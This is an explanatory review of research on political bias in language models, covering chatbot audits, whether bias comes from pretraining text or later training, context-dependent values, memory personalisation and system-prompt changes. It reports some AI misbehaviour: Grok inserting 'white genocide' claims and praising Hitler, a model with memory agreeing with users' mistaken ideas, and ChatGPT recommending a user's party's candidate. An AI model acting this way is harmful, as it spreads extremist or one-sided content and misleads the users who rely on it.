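The claim that models lean left comes mostly from tests of what they argue. In mid-2026, the Washington Post tested whether six chatbots gave balanced responses to political questions (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the shares of left-only answers: 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share was 50 percent even for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles.

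These percentages measure one-sidedness more than distance from the centre. An argument for slightly higher taxes on the rich counts the same as a demand to abolish billionaires if neither mentions the other side. An answer that gives both sides counts as balanced even if it clearly favours one. The audit seems to have had only about 30 questions, judging by the percentages, so a single answer moves a model's score by around 3 points.

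The scoring uses equal treatment as the baseline for every question, which leads to some strange results. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that it could strengthen the economy. This counts towards Gemini's balance, though many people would think better of the other five models for leaving it out. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would have to misrepresent one or the other.

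In a larger 2025 study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, they perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. With ratings like these, researchers don't have to define "left", but people may perceive an accurate statement as slanted if it helps the other party.

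Neither test shows how a model responds when a user wants help with a decision. Pradhan and colleagues tested this on public policy. Some models nearly always backed the user, one pressed its own position, and others mostly abstained.

### Bias, consensus or caution?

The most charitable explanation for a left lean is that models agree with experts. This explains the lean well on questions with a large factual part, such as whether human activity is warming the planet, where a model that took a middle position would be wrong. It explains it much less well on the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against although most Americans support it. That question depends partly on evidence about deterrence, but also on whether the state may kill a murderer at all, and experts have no special authority on that. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also chose topics that tend to involve trade-offs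 between values, so expert consensus can explain less of their result.

Consensus can't explain the Waterloo results either, because the evidence for a policy doesn't depend on whether a government has adopted it. Caution better explains those results and Gemini's tendency to present both sides. But caution doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 80 percent of the questions, since a cautious model would have mentioned the other side.

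Models do still lean in what they argue about contested values, although the size of the lean varies greatly between models and the Post's scoring probably exaggerates it. A single left–right score describes this lean poorly. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones. On Lee and colleagues' economic questions, the open-weight models' errors leaned further towards intervention than the closed models' did. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would make sense if models' views on culture were separate from their beliefs about economics.

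Claude models show the same split. Opus 4.6's errors about economic effects leaned towards the market, while many of the answers Opus 4.8 gave the Post contained only left-leaning arguments and none contained only right-leaning ones. If the two versions behave similarly, Claude's answers could lean towards the market when someone asks how a minimum wage affects employment, and to the left when someone asks whether to vote for one.

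## Does the bias come from the training text or from later training?

A chatbot that argues for higher taxes on the rich may have learned the position from web pages during pretraining, or from the example answers and rewards used in later training. If it comes from the pretraining text, the base model should already lean the same way before later training, and assistants built on the same base model should lean alike even when different developers train them. If it comes from later training, the base model should have little or no lean, and the assistant's lean should depend on the developer.

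Early comparisons seemed to show that the bias came from later training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) summarise the first large test, by Santurkar and colleagues, as showing that base models started further right and moved left with later training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar difference in several other studies, mostly of American politics.

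A questionnaire is a poor test of a base model, because base models often don't respond to a question by answering it. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" a probability of about 55 percent. Its spread between questions was only 9 points, compared with 41 for the finished version. If a base model's answers stay near the middle, it may have no lean, or the test may have failed to detect one.

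### What the training text contains

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six collections used to train open models, and had two AI models sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
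|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

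Most of the text has no political lean, but left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text in every collection. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier recognised 75 percent of right-leaning news articles in a check but only 59 percent of left-leaning ones. The post-training text contains less politics than the pretraining text but is much more one-sided, so these figures give some support to both explanations.

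Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state and restrictive migration. For each policy, they subtracted the number of documents opposing it from the number supporting it and divided by the total, so 300 documents in favour and 100 against would score 0.5. To score the models on the same policies, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, using many different wordings.

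The scores for text and model were strongly correlated, at 0.88 on average. For Olmo 3, the correlation between the base model and its main pretraining text was already 0.92, and it rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers. Every version of Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction on each policy, although the base model leaned less strongly. Pythia was the exception. Its correlation was 0.66, which could have been due to chance, because many of its answers were unusable.

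These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They rest on only eight policies, and the four pretraining collections favour and oppose nearly the same policies, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Olmo's training text about as well as Falcon's own. A correlation also shows only whether the model and its training text favour the same policies more than others, so a model could be well to the left of its training text on all eight and still score close to 1. Ceron and colleagues describe the result as an association and don't claim that the text caused the answers.

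### Changing the text

To show that training text causes bias, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model changes. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining copies of each model on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, then gave every copy the Political Compass Test.

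The models generally shifted left or right in line with the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The biggest change was in RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Its score for social values went from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side, on a scale that runs to 10 in each direction. Most of the other shifts were small. Both models are primitive by current standards, and the Political Compass Test is sensitive to wording, so the direction of the shifts is more informative than their size.

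*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. The researchers report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that this news is 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set based on Common Crawl. When they gave an open-weight model additional pretraining on such news, its answers changed. They also found that commercial models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Those languages differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it is what one would expect if the experiment's result holds more widely.

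The team tested commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. The newer models have evidently learned more of this text, though completing a phrase is not the same as endorsing it.

These experiments show that pretraining text can produce a bias, but not how much of a finished assistant's bias comes from it, because later training might strengthen, cancel or mask the effect.

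### Is bias built into language models?

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows from the design of these models, so later training can't get rid of it. He is mainly concerned with prejudice against social groups, but the reasoning would apply to other kinds of bias as well. He gives three statements about nurses that are all statistically true in America:

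- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses usually wear blue on the job.
- Nurses usually wear dresses to formal events.

One pattern in text about nurses is part of what the word "nurse" means. A second happens to be true, and using it to guess who in a hospital is a nurse does no harm. A third, that most nurses are women, also happens to be true, but most people would find it inappropriate for a party guest to rely on it to pick out the women as likely nurses and overlook the men. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and all three patterns help it do so. Resnik concludes that a model has no basis for telling them apart.

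Resnik doubts that later training can fix the bias. Later training relies on the judgement of a far smaller group of people, who have biases of their own. The usual method also penalises a model for moving too far from where it started, because otherwise it could lose the abilities that made it useful. Resnik cites work by Hofmann and others in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

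One weakness is that the training text also contains people's objections to stereotypes, so a model can learn from text alone that many people consider the inference about the dress unfair. Resnik accepts that models can describe the difference, but replies that this doesn't show they respect it internally. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, since he also says that good behaviour on benchmarks wouldn't be enough to change his mind. He acknowledges that he hasn't proved that models lack the distinction, and that his conclusion assumes a general-purpose model trained only on a huge, largely unselected sample of text. Developers who select their text more carefully, or train on images as well, already depart somewhat from those assumptions.

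Even if Resnik is right that some bias is inevitable, his argument doesn't establish how large it will be or which way a finished assistant will lean. Two developers could start with equally biased base models and end up with assistants that lean in opposite directions.

### Seven models before and after

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, make the most direct case for later training. They compared the base and finished versions of seven open-weight models, four of them Chinese, two American and one French. The test measured which countries the models favoured in international disputes:

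1. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, the other country shoots it down, and they disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate.
2. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, in both orders.
3. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in reply to the first question and its opponent in reply to the second. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed like this.
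4. They read the probabilities that the model gave to the answers A and B, and calculated the log-odds in favour of China.

Log-odds of zero mean that the model is equally likely to side with either country. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which is close to even. The finished version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The difference is 3.06, so later training multiplied the odds by *e*^3.06, or about 21. (The paper calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the odds ended up.)

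The other Chinese models moved much less:

| Model | Base version | Finished version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would still occur 12.5 percent of the time (*p* = 0.125). A model can also move away from China without favouring its developer's country. When the prompts were in English, the finished version of Mistral, the French model, was clearly unfavourable to France.

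Two of the six also have doubtful starting points. GLM's base version was much more hostile to China than the other base models, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already trained on instructions. Mistral's base version gave A and B a combined probability of less than 0.1%, so the test hardly measured its preferences. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

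That leaves Qwen as the strongest case. Its base version gave nearly all its probability to A or B, so it was answering in the right format. But a base model can answer A or B without connecting the letters to the scenario, and then it would look neutral whatever associations it had learned. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden leanings in the base models. Adding disputes in which one country is plainly the aggressor would help test for this. If Qwen's base version blamed the aggressor, its near-neutral score on the other disputes would be much more convincing.

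The test may also exaggerate the lean of the finished version. When Qwen had to give its reasons in a sentence or two before choosing, its log-odds fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and it picked China's side barely more than half the time. GLM's lean grew instead, with its log-odds moving from −0.10 to −2.47. The 18 to 1 odds therefore describe Qwen's immediate choice of a letter, and a user who asks for an explanation might see little of that lean.

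When Bladon and Bent repeated the test with invented countries, Qwen favoured Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and English-sounding Bretherland least. Neither country has a record that Qwen could have read about, so this preference can't come from a list of pro-Chinese facts taught in later training. Later training may have taught Qwen to favour a group of associations it had already learned from its pretraining text, in which case both stages contributed.

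Audits that cover only finished models can't show whether a bias came from the training text or from later training. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more highly than three Western models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. The researchers suggest that Western writing in the training data explains the good ratings for Western leaders. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning also routinely included references to avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, which looks more like the result of later training.

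### Example answers and preferences

"Later training" covers at least two stages, and they don't have the same effect. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through both. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They then proceeded as follows:

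1. They trained each base model on one of two sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers generated by a model.
2. At regular intervals, they saved a copy of the model and had it answer every question five times.
3. GPT-4o judged how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 percent.
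4. They continued training the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and measured the changes in the same way.

Training on WildChat's example answers raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca's left the neutral share almost unchanged but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts resemble the example answers, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. The makers of both sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no plan to change their answers on immigration.

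The preference training that followed usually moved the models less than the earlier training did, but it still changed their values. Bhatia and colleagues report that it changed little, though their own figures are more mixed. With one popular set of preferences, support on climate change rose by 1 to 27 points depending on the training method, and support on immigration rose by 2 to 18. The largest of these changes exceeds the 15 points that Alpaca produced.

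They think the effects were small because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style or length. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. One method that trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, now raised support for immigration by 53 points. When they rewarded the opposing side, the same method moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, the standard method with a reward model, still changed almost nothing because it penalises departures from the model's starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

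A developer can therefore give a model new values through preference training, but with the usual data and settings, the model tends to keep the values it learned from example answers. Bhatia and colleagues note that a later analysis of Google's Gemini found a similar pattern for safety.

*Value Drifts* doesn't examine pretraining, so it can't show how much of an assistant's lean comes from the pretraining text. The WildChat result also leaves part of the question open, since it doesn't explain where GPT-3.5 got the neutrality that a new model may learn from its answers.

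### Reward models have a starting point too

A developer who builds a reward model usually starts with an existing language model and trains it to score answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the scores keep traces of that starting model. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma:

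1. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 versions, half of which asked about the worst thing.
2. They submitted every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer and ranked the tokens by score.
3. They looked up the ranks of words from a psychological dictionary. Some of these words concern individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and others concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

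Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked the relationship words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences, the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

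To find out where the difference began, Christian and colleagues measured how likely the language models themselves were to give the same words as answers. The pattern appeared in both the finished and base versions of Llama and Gemma. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preferences. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Another team's reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

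Those training runs started from the finished versions of Llama and Gemma, so they don't by themselves show that a bias persists from pretraining. That conclusion also depends on comparing word probabilities in the base versions. Single words are a narrow test too, since favoring "freedom" over "love" is weak evidence of what a model would advise on pensions. Still, Resnik's argument gives reason to expect the gap to persist, as it did.

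The mathematics of reward training helps explain why the starting model matters so much. Christian and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the start. For two possible answers, A and B, it implies that

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp[β(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)]

Here *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and β determines how far the scores can move the model from its starting point. Suppose that, before this stage, a model is three times as likely to recommend operating on the 81-year-old father as waiting. If both recommendations get the same score, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If operating scores enough above waiting to double the odds, they become 6 to 1. For the odds to become even, waiting would have to score enough above operating to divide them by three.

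This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found. If the preferred and rejected answers take the same position, their rewards are nearly equal and the model keeps whatever lean it had. Christian and colleagues add that the reward scores also depend on pretraining. If the developer builds the reward model on the same base model as the assistant, the base model's lean can enter the formula twice, through the starting odds and through the scores.

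### Does rewarding truth produce a left lean?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers can't avoid a left lean if they train models to be honest and harmless. Honesty requires a model to accept the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. Training for harmlessness emphasises avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which are central to liberal morality. Developers' guidelines also leave out values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Hagendorff therefore thinks researchers are wrong to treat the lean as a defect.

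Training models to follow guidelines on honesty and harm could plausibly push their answers to the left, but calling this inevitable is too strong. OpenAI and Google both train their models to be honest and harmless, yet in the Washington Post's audit GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. Avoiding harm doesn't always favour the left either, since opponents of abortion also believe they are preventing harm.

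In 2024, Fulay and colleagues tested whether reward models trained for honesty also score left-leaning statements higher. They trained models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, such as basic scientific facts, to score true statements higher. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

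The training sets contained very little political content, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A basic model that counts short sequences of words showed a similar lean when trained on one of the four sets, so style may explain that result, but it doesn't explain the other three.

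In the regression for the truth-trained models, the left lean was strongest on labour unions and less than a third as large on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, the models favoured the right-leaning statements. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that the models lean left because the facts support the left, since the lean should then have been strongest where a political dispute is mostly about facts. Facts matter to all these disputes, but scientific facts alone can't establish how much power unions should have.

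The lean may instead come from the starting model. Fulay and colleagues built their reward models on Pythia, whose pretraining text has about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Learning to score statements may have brought out a lean that was already there. A simple control would be to train the same models to reward *false* statements. If truth causes the lean, it should reverse, whereas a lean inherited from Pythia should mostly remain.

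Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. In a related test, *PolBiX* (2025) had six finished models judge whether claims were true. Judgemental wording affected their verdicts more than the political leaning of a claim did, and only a few models showed signs of political bias. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, larger models usually leaned further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when comparing finished models with German political parties. This may be because larger models are better at picking up the politics of their training text, or because they are better at learning what their trainers reward.

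### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the teams varied different things. Christian and colleagues kept the preferences the same and found that changing the starting model mattered. Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers mattered when they gave different ones to the same starting models. Both results can be right, and neither design shows which influence is larger.

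The findings of Ceron and colleagues also agree with those of Bladon and Bent more than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, most base models had weak leanings, which later training usually strengthened. Ceron and colleagues emphasise that the direction stayed the same, which a correlation detects well. Bladon and Bent emphasise that the base models were close to neutral, but they measured this with answer letters, which base models handle badly. Some of the apparent conflict would probably disappear if both teams used the same test.

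The source of the bias probably also depends on the topic. On domestic policy, the large collections of training text mostly lean the same way, so a model has a consistent pattern to learn. In international disputes, each side publishes its own account, and these accounts may largely cancel out until later training favours one of them. This is a guess, but it would explain why Qwen's base version looked neutral even though Waight and colleagues could change a model's answers by adding a lot of text from one side. In medicine, the old adjustment for kidney function is clear evidence that the bias comes from the training text. GPT-4 reproduced the abandoned multiplier almost exactly, and it is hard to see how people comparing answers could have taught it that number.

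Bladon and Bent propose testing models such as Olmo, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. This would show at which stage a bias first appears in the answers, but not whether that stage created the bias or only taught the model to answer questions in a way that revealed it.

A better experiment would vary both the text and the later training. Researchers could take one base model and continue pretraining two copies, one on left-leaning text and one on right-leaning text. They would then teach each copy to answer questions, using either examples with no political content, such as recipes and arithmetic, or examples that lean the opposite way from the text. All the versions would write free replies to the same questions. The two explanations predict these leanings:

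| Pretraining text | Example answers | If the text decides | If later training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | No politics | Left | None |
| Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left | Right |
| Right-leaning | No politics | Right | None |
| Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Right | Left |

The versions trained on recipes and arithmetic matter most because they would have learned to answer questions without learning any political positions from the examples. Any difference in their political lean would therefore have to come from the training text. If they leaned differently but the one-sided examples could still reverse the lean, both explanations would be partly right, and the size of the changes would show how much each stage contributed. The researchers would need to use the two kinds of text in realistic proportions, since enough of either could outweigh the other. People would also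 have to write the neutral examples, because answers generated by an existing assistant might share its lean.

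## How much does the setting of use change the answer?

A trained model has the same parameters for every user, but its answers vary with the setting. A model can favour one country when it writes a news article and another when it writes a Reddit post. Some researchers conclude that a model has no single set of values, only positions that depend on the task. If so, the claim "this model leans left" is incomplete, because it may hold only for some tasks.

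### Are a model's values coherent?

Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that large models have stable values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The team then calculated a score for each outcome, so that a model usually picks the one with the higher score. A model's values are coherent in this sense if a single set of scores predicts its choices. No set of scores could predict the choices of a model that preferred a cure for Alzheimer's to a million dollars, the million dollars to saving 100 elephants, and saving the elephants to the cure.

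Coherence rose with model size, and models from different developers had similar values. The results also held across translation into seven languages, rewording, new option labels and unrelated text before the question, but none of these changes gave the model a different task.

Trhlik and colleagues varied the deployment context, the task and setting in which a question reaches the model. They framed each choice as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and added a "neutral" version with only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made more than 1.2 million choices.

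In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. For 76.7 percent of the combinations of country and trait, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two contexts. This figure overstates the instability, because five contexts make ten pairs and a difference in any one pair counts. A stricter test compared two contexts at a time and ignored choices that changed when the options swapped places. In that test, 37 percent of comparisons showed a significant difference.

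For Llama 3.3 70B, a new context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 percent. Changing the randomness setting did so in 5 percent, about as often as expected by chance, so ordinary noise doesn't explain the effect of context.

Many of these shifts are harmless because traits such as "vibes" have no correct ranking. About half of the rankings for democracy and life expectancy also changed, which is more troubling because a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on what the user is writing. However, the average gap between richer countries (the Global North) and poorer ones (the Global South) changed by only 0.4 places on these two traits, compared with 1.9 places on matters of taste, so the changes in democracy and life expectancy rankings happened mostly within each group.

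All five models ranked the Global North higher in the neutral version than they did on average across contexts, and the Global South higher in vlog scripts. An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini, which used bare questions, found a strong preference for the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that bare questions bring out more of this preference than other tasks do.

### Trade-offs between outcomes

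The second experiment followed Mazeika's method with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, rescued animals and the shutdown of the model itself. Choices between pairs reveal only how far apart two scores are, so Trhlik and colleagues set the score for "no change" to zero in every context. They could then divide one score by another to get an exchange rate, which shows how much one outcome counts compared with another. With invented scores, it works like this:

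| Context | Score for averting one death | Score for gaining $1 million | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 6 | 2 | 6 ÷ 2 = 3.0 |
| School essay | 6 | 5 | 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 |

Averting a death counts three times as much as the money in the news article, but only 1.2 times as much in the school essay. The model would usually choose to avert the death in both, but the death's weight relative to the money is 2.5 times as large in the news article.

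In the actual study, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes. Between two contexts, the typical change was 1.55-fold. Rates become erratic when the score in the denominator is close to zero, which may be why some of Mistral's changed more than 150-fold. The rate between a human life and a large sum of money changed 1.89-fold at the median.

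The broad order of the outcomes was much more stable. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.96 across pairs of contexts, and the models ranked world events such as nuclear war similarly across tasks. Their rankings of human lives and of outcomes for the model itself were less stable. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

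Mazeika's team therefore seems to be right about the broad order of a model's values, but the exchange rates don't look like fixed properties of a model. The disagreement is also partly about what "coherent" means, because a model can make perfectly consistent choices within each task and still use different scores in different tasks, as in the invented example.

It is less clear whether the model's values change. A vlog script is in the first person, so the model may be writing what a vlogger would say, just as a speechwriter can write for a client without adopting the client's opinions. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context alters the model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects. The distinction matters for theories of models' preferences, but people who read the article or watch the vlog get the same slant either way.

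The researchers also suggest that the effect comes from pretraining, since models from three countries showed it. This is weak evidence, because all five models had also been through post-training.

### The language of the prompt

Bladon and Bent compared base and finished models on international disputes, which they also translated into French and Chinese. In English, the odds were about 4 to 1 against the finished version of Mistral, the French model, siding with France (log-odds −1.46 ± 0.33). In French, the odds were about 1.6 to 1 in favour (log-odds +0.45 ± 0.17).

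The English figure is unreliable, because Mistral assigned only 9 percent of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, compared with 60 percent in French. Mistral was also the only French model in the test, and a small one. Claude translated the disputes into the style of each country's news agency, AFP for French and Xinhua for Chinese, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the agency's style.

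Using Chinese had a less consistent effect. Five of the seven finished models moved towards China, but the base models had too, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Qwen, the most pro-Chinese model in English, became less so in Chinese, with its log-odds falling from +2.91 to +1.92. Language also affects some models more than others, as Barmettler found with the Swiss referendums.

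The language of the material may matter as much as the language of the question. When Bladon and Bent translated only the description of the dispute into Chinese and left the question in English, Mistral's answers shifted as much as when they translated both. Translating only the question produced about two-thirds of that shift. Someone who pastes in a Chinese news report and asks about it in English might therefore get an answer closer to what a Chinese speaker would get. However, the doubts about Mistral's English scores apply here too.

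### What the chatbot remembers

Chatbots can also store details from earlier conversations and use them in later answers. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without the user explicitly asking it to, so people may not know what their chatbot has stored about them.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT political personas through its memory or custom instructions, and ChatGPT's answers followed the personas' politics (*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*). Real accounts may contain much weaker signals of a user's politics. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers tested the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension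 sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

The researchers asked each question twice per setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, memory accounts for only 0.1 points of that difference.

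The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations (*p* < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party (*p* < 0.05). These significance levels imply 95 percent margins of error of at most about ±0.07 for the first result and ±0.10 for the second. The shift towards the user's party could therefore be close to zero or as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

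The project describes the first result as "more partisan slant", but a wider gap between answers shows only that memory changed the slant, not that it increased it. In one published example, memory made the answer more balanced. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. In the other, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and a −3 answer with it on that recommended the Democratic candidate.

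The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and attributes the shift to what the answers emphasised. According to a passage from the audit quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

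A shift of a tenth of a point is too small for most users to notice, but it is an average, so the answers could change a lot for a few people and not at all for many. The results are preliminary, and they don't capture all personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

Memory can also make answers less accurate. InternetUA's *Небажані наслідки. Попередня пам’ять в ШІ може погіршувати його відповіді* (2026) describes experiments by the software company Writer. Without memory, a model correctly identified a business as capital-intensive and losing many customers. Given a history containing the user's mistaken ideas about finance, it agreed with the mistakes or drew wrong conclusions from the user's earlier preferences. This resembles sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever position the user states, except that the user stated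 it in an earlier conversation.

### What the company's instructions can override

The system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions, is part of the text that the model continues, so it can affect the probability of every token in the reply. Post-training also teaches assistants to follow such instructions, and they may do so even when an instruction conflicts with another trained habit, such as giving balanced answers. A company can therefore change the answers given to all its users at once by editing the prompt, and can reverse the change just as quickly.

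In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of prompt changes and monitor the bot around the clock.

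In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code update that was active for 16 hours, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update had added old instructions to the prompt, telling Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct", and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

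The May instruction was about a particular topic, so anyone who read it could have predicted roughly what would happen. The July instructions that xAI identified were about style and didn't mention Jews or Hitler. Publishing system prompts would therefore make the first kind of problem easier to detect than the second.

Both explanations come from the company responsible, which had a reason to blame a prompt rather than its model. Even if they are accurate, Grok's training may have contributed, because another model might have matched the tone of an extremist thread without praising Hitler. Researchers could test this by giving the same instructions and threads to several models.

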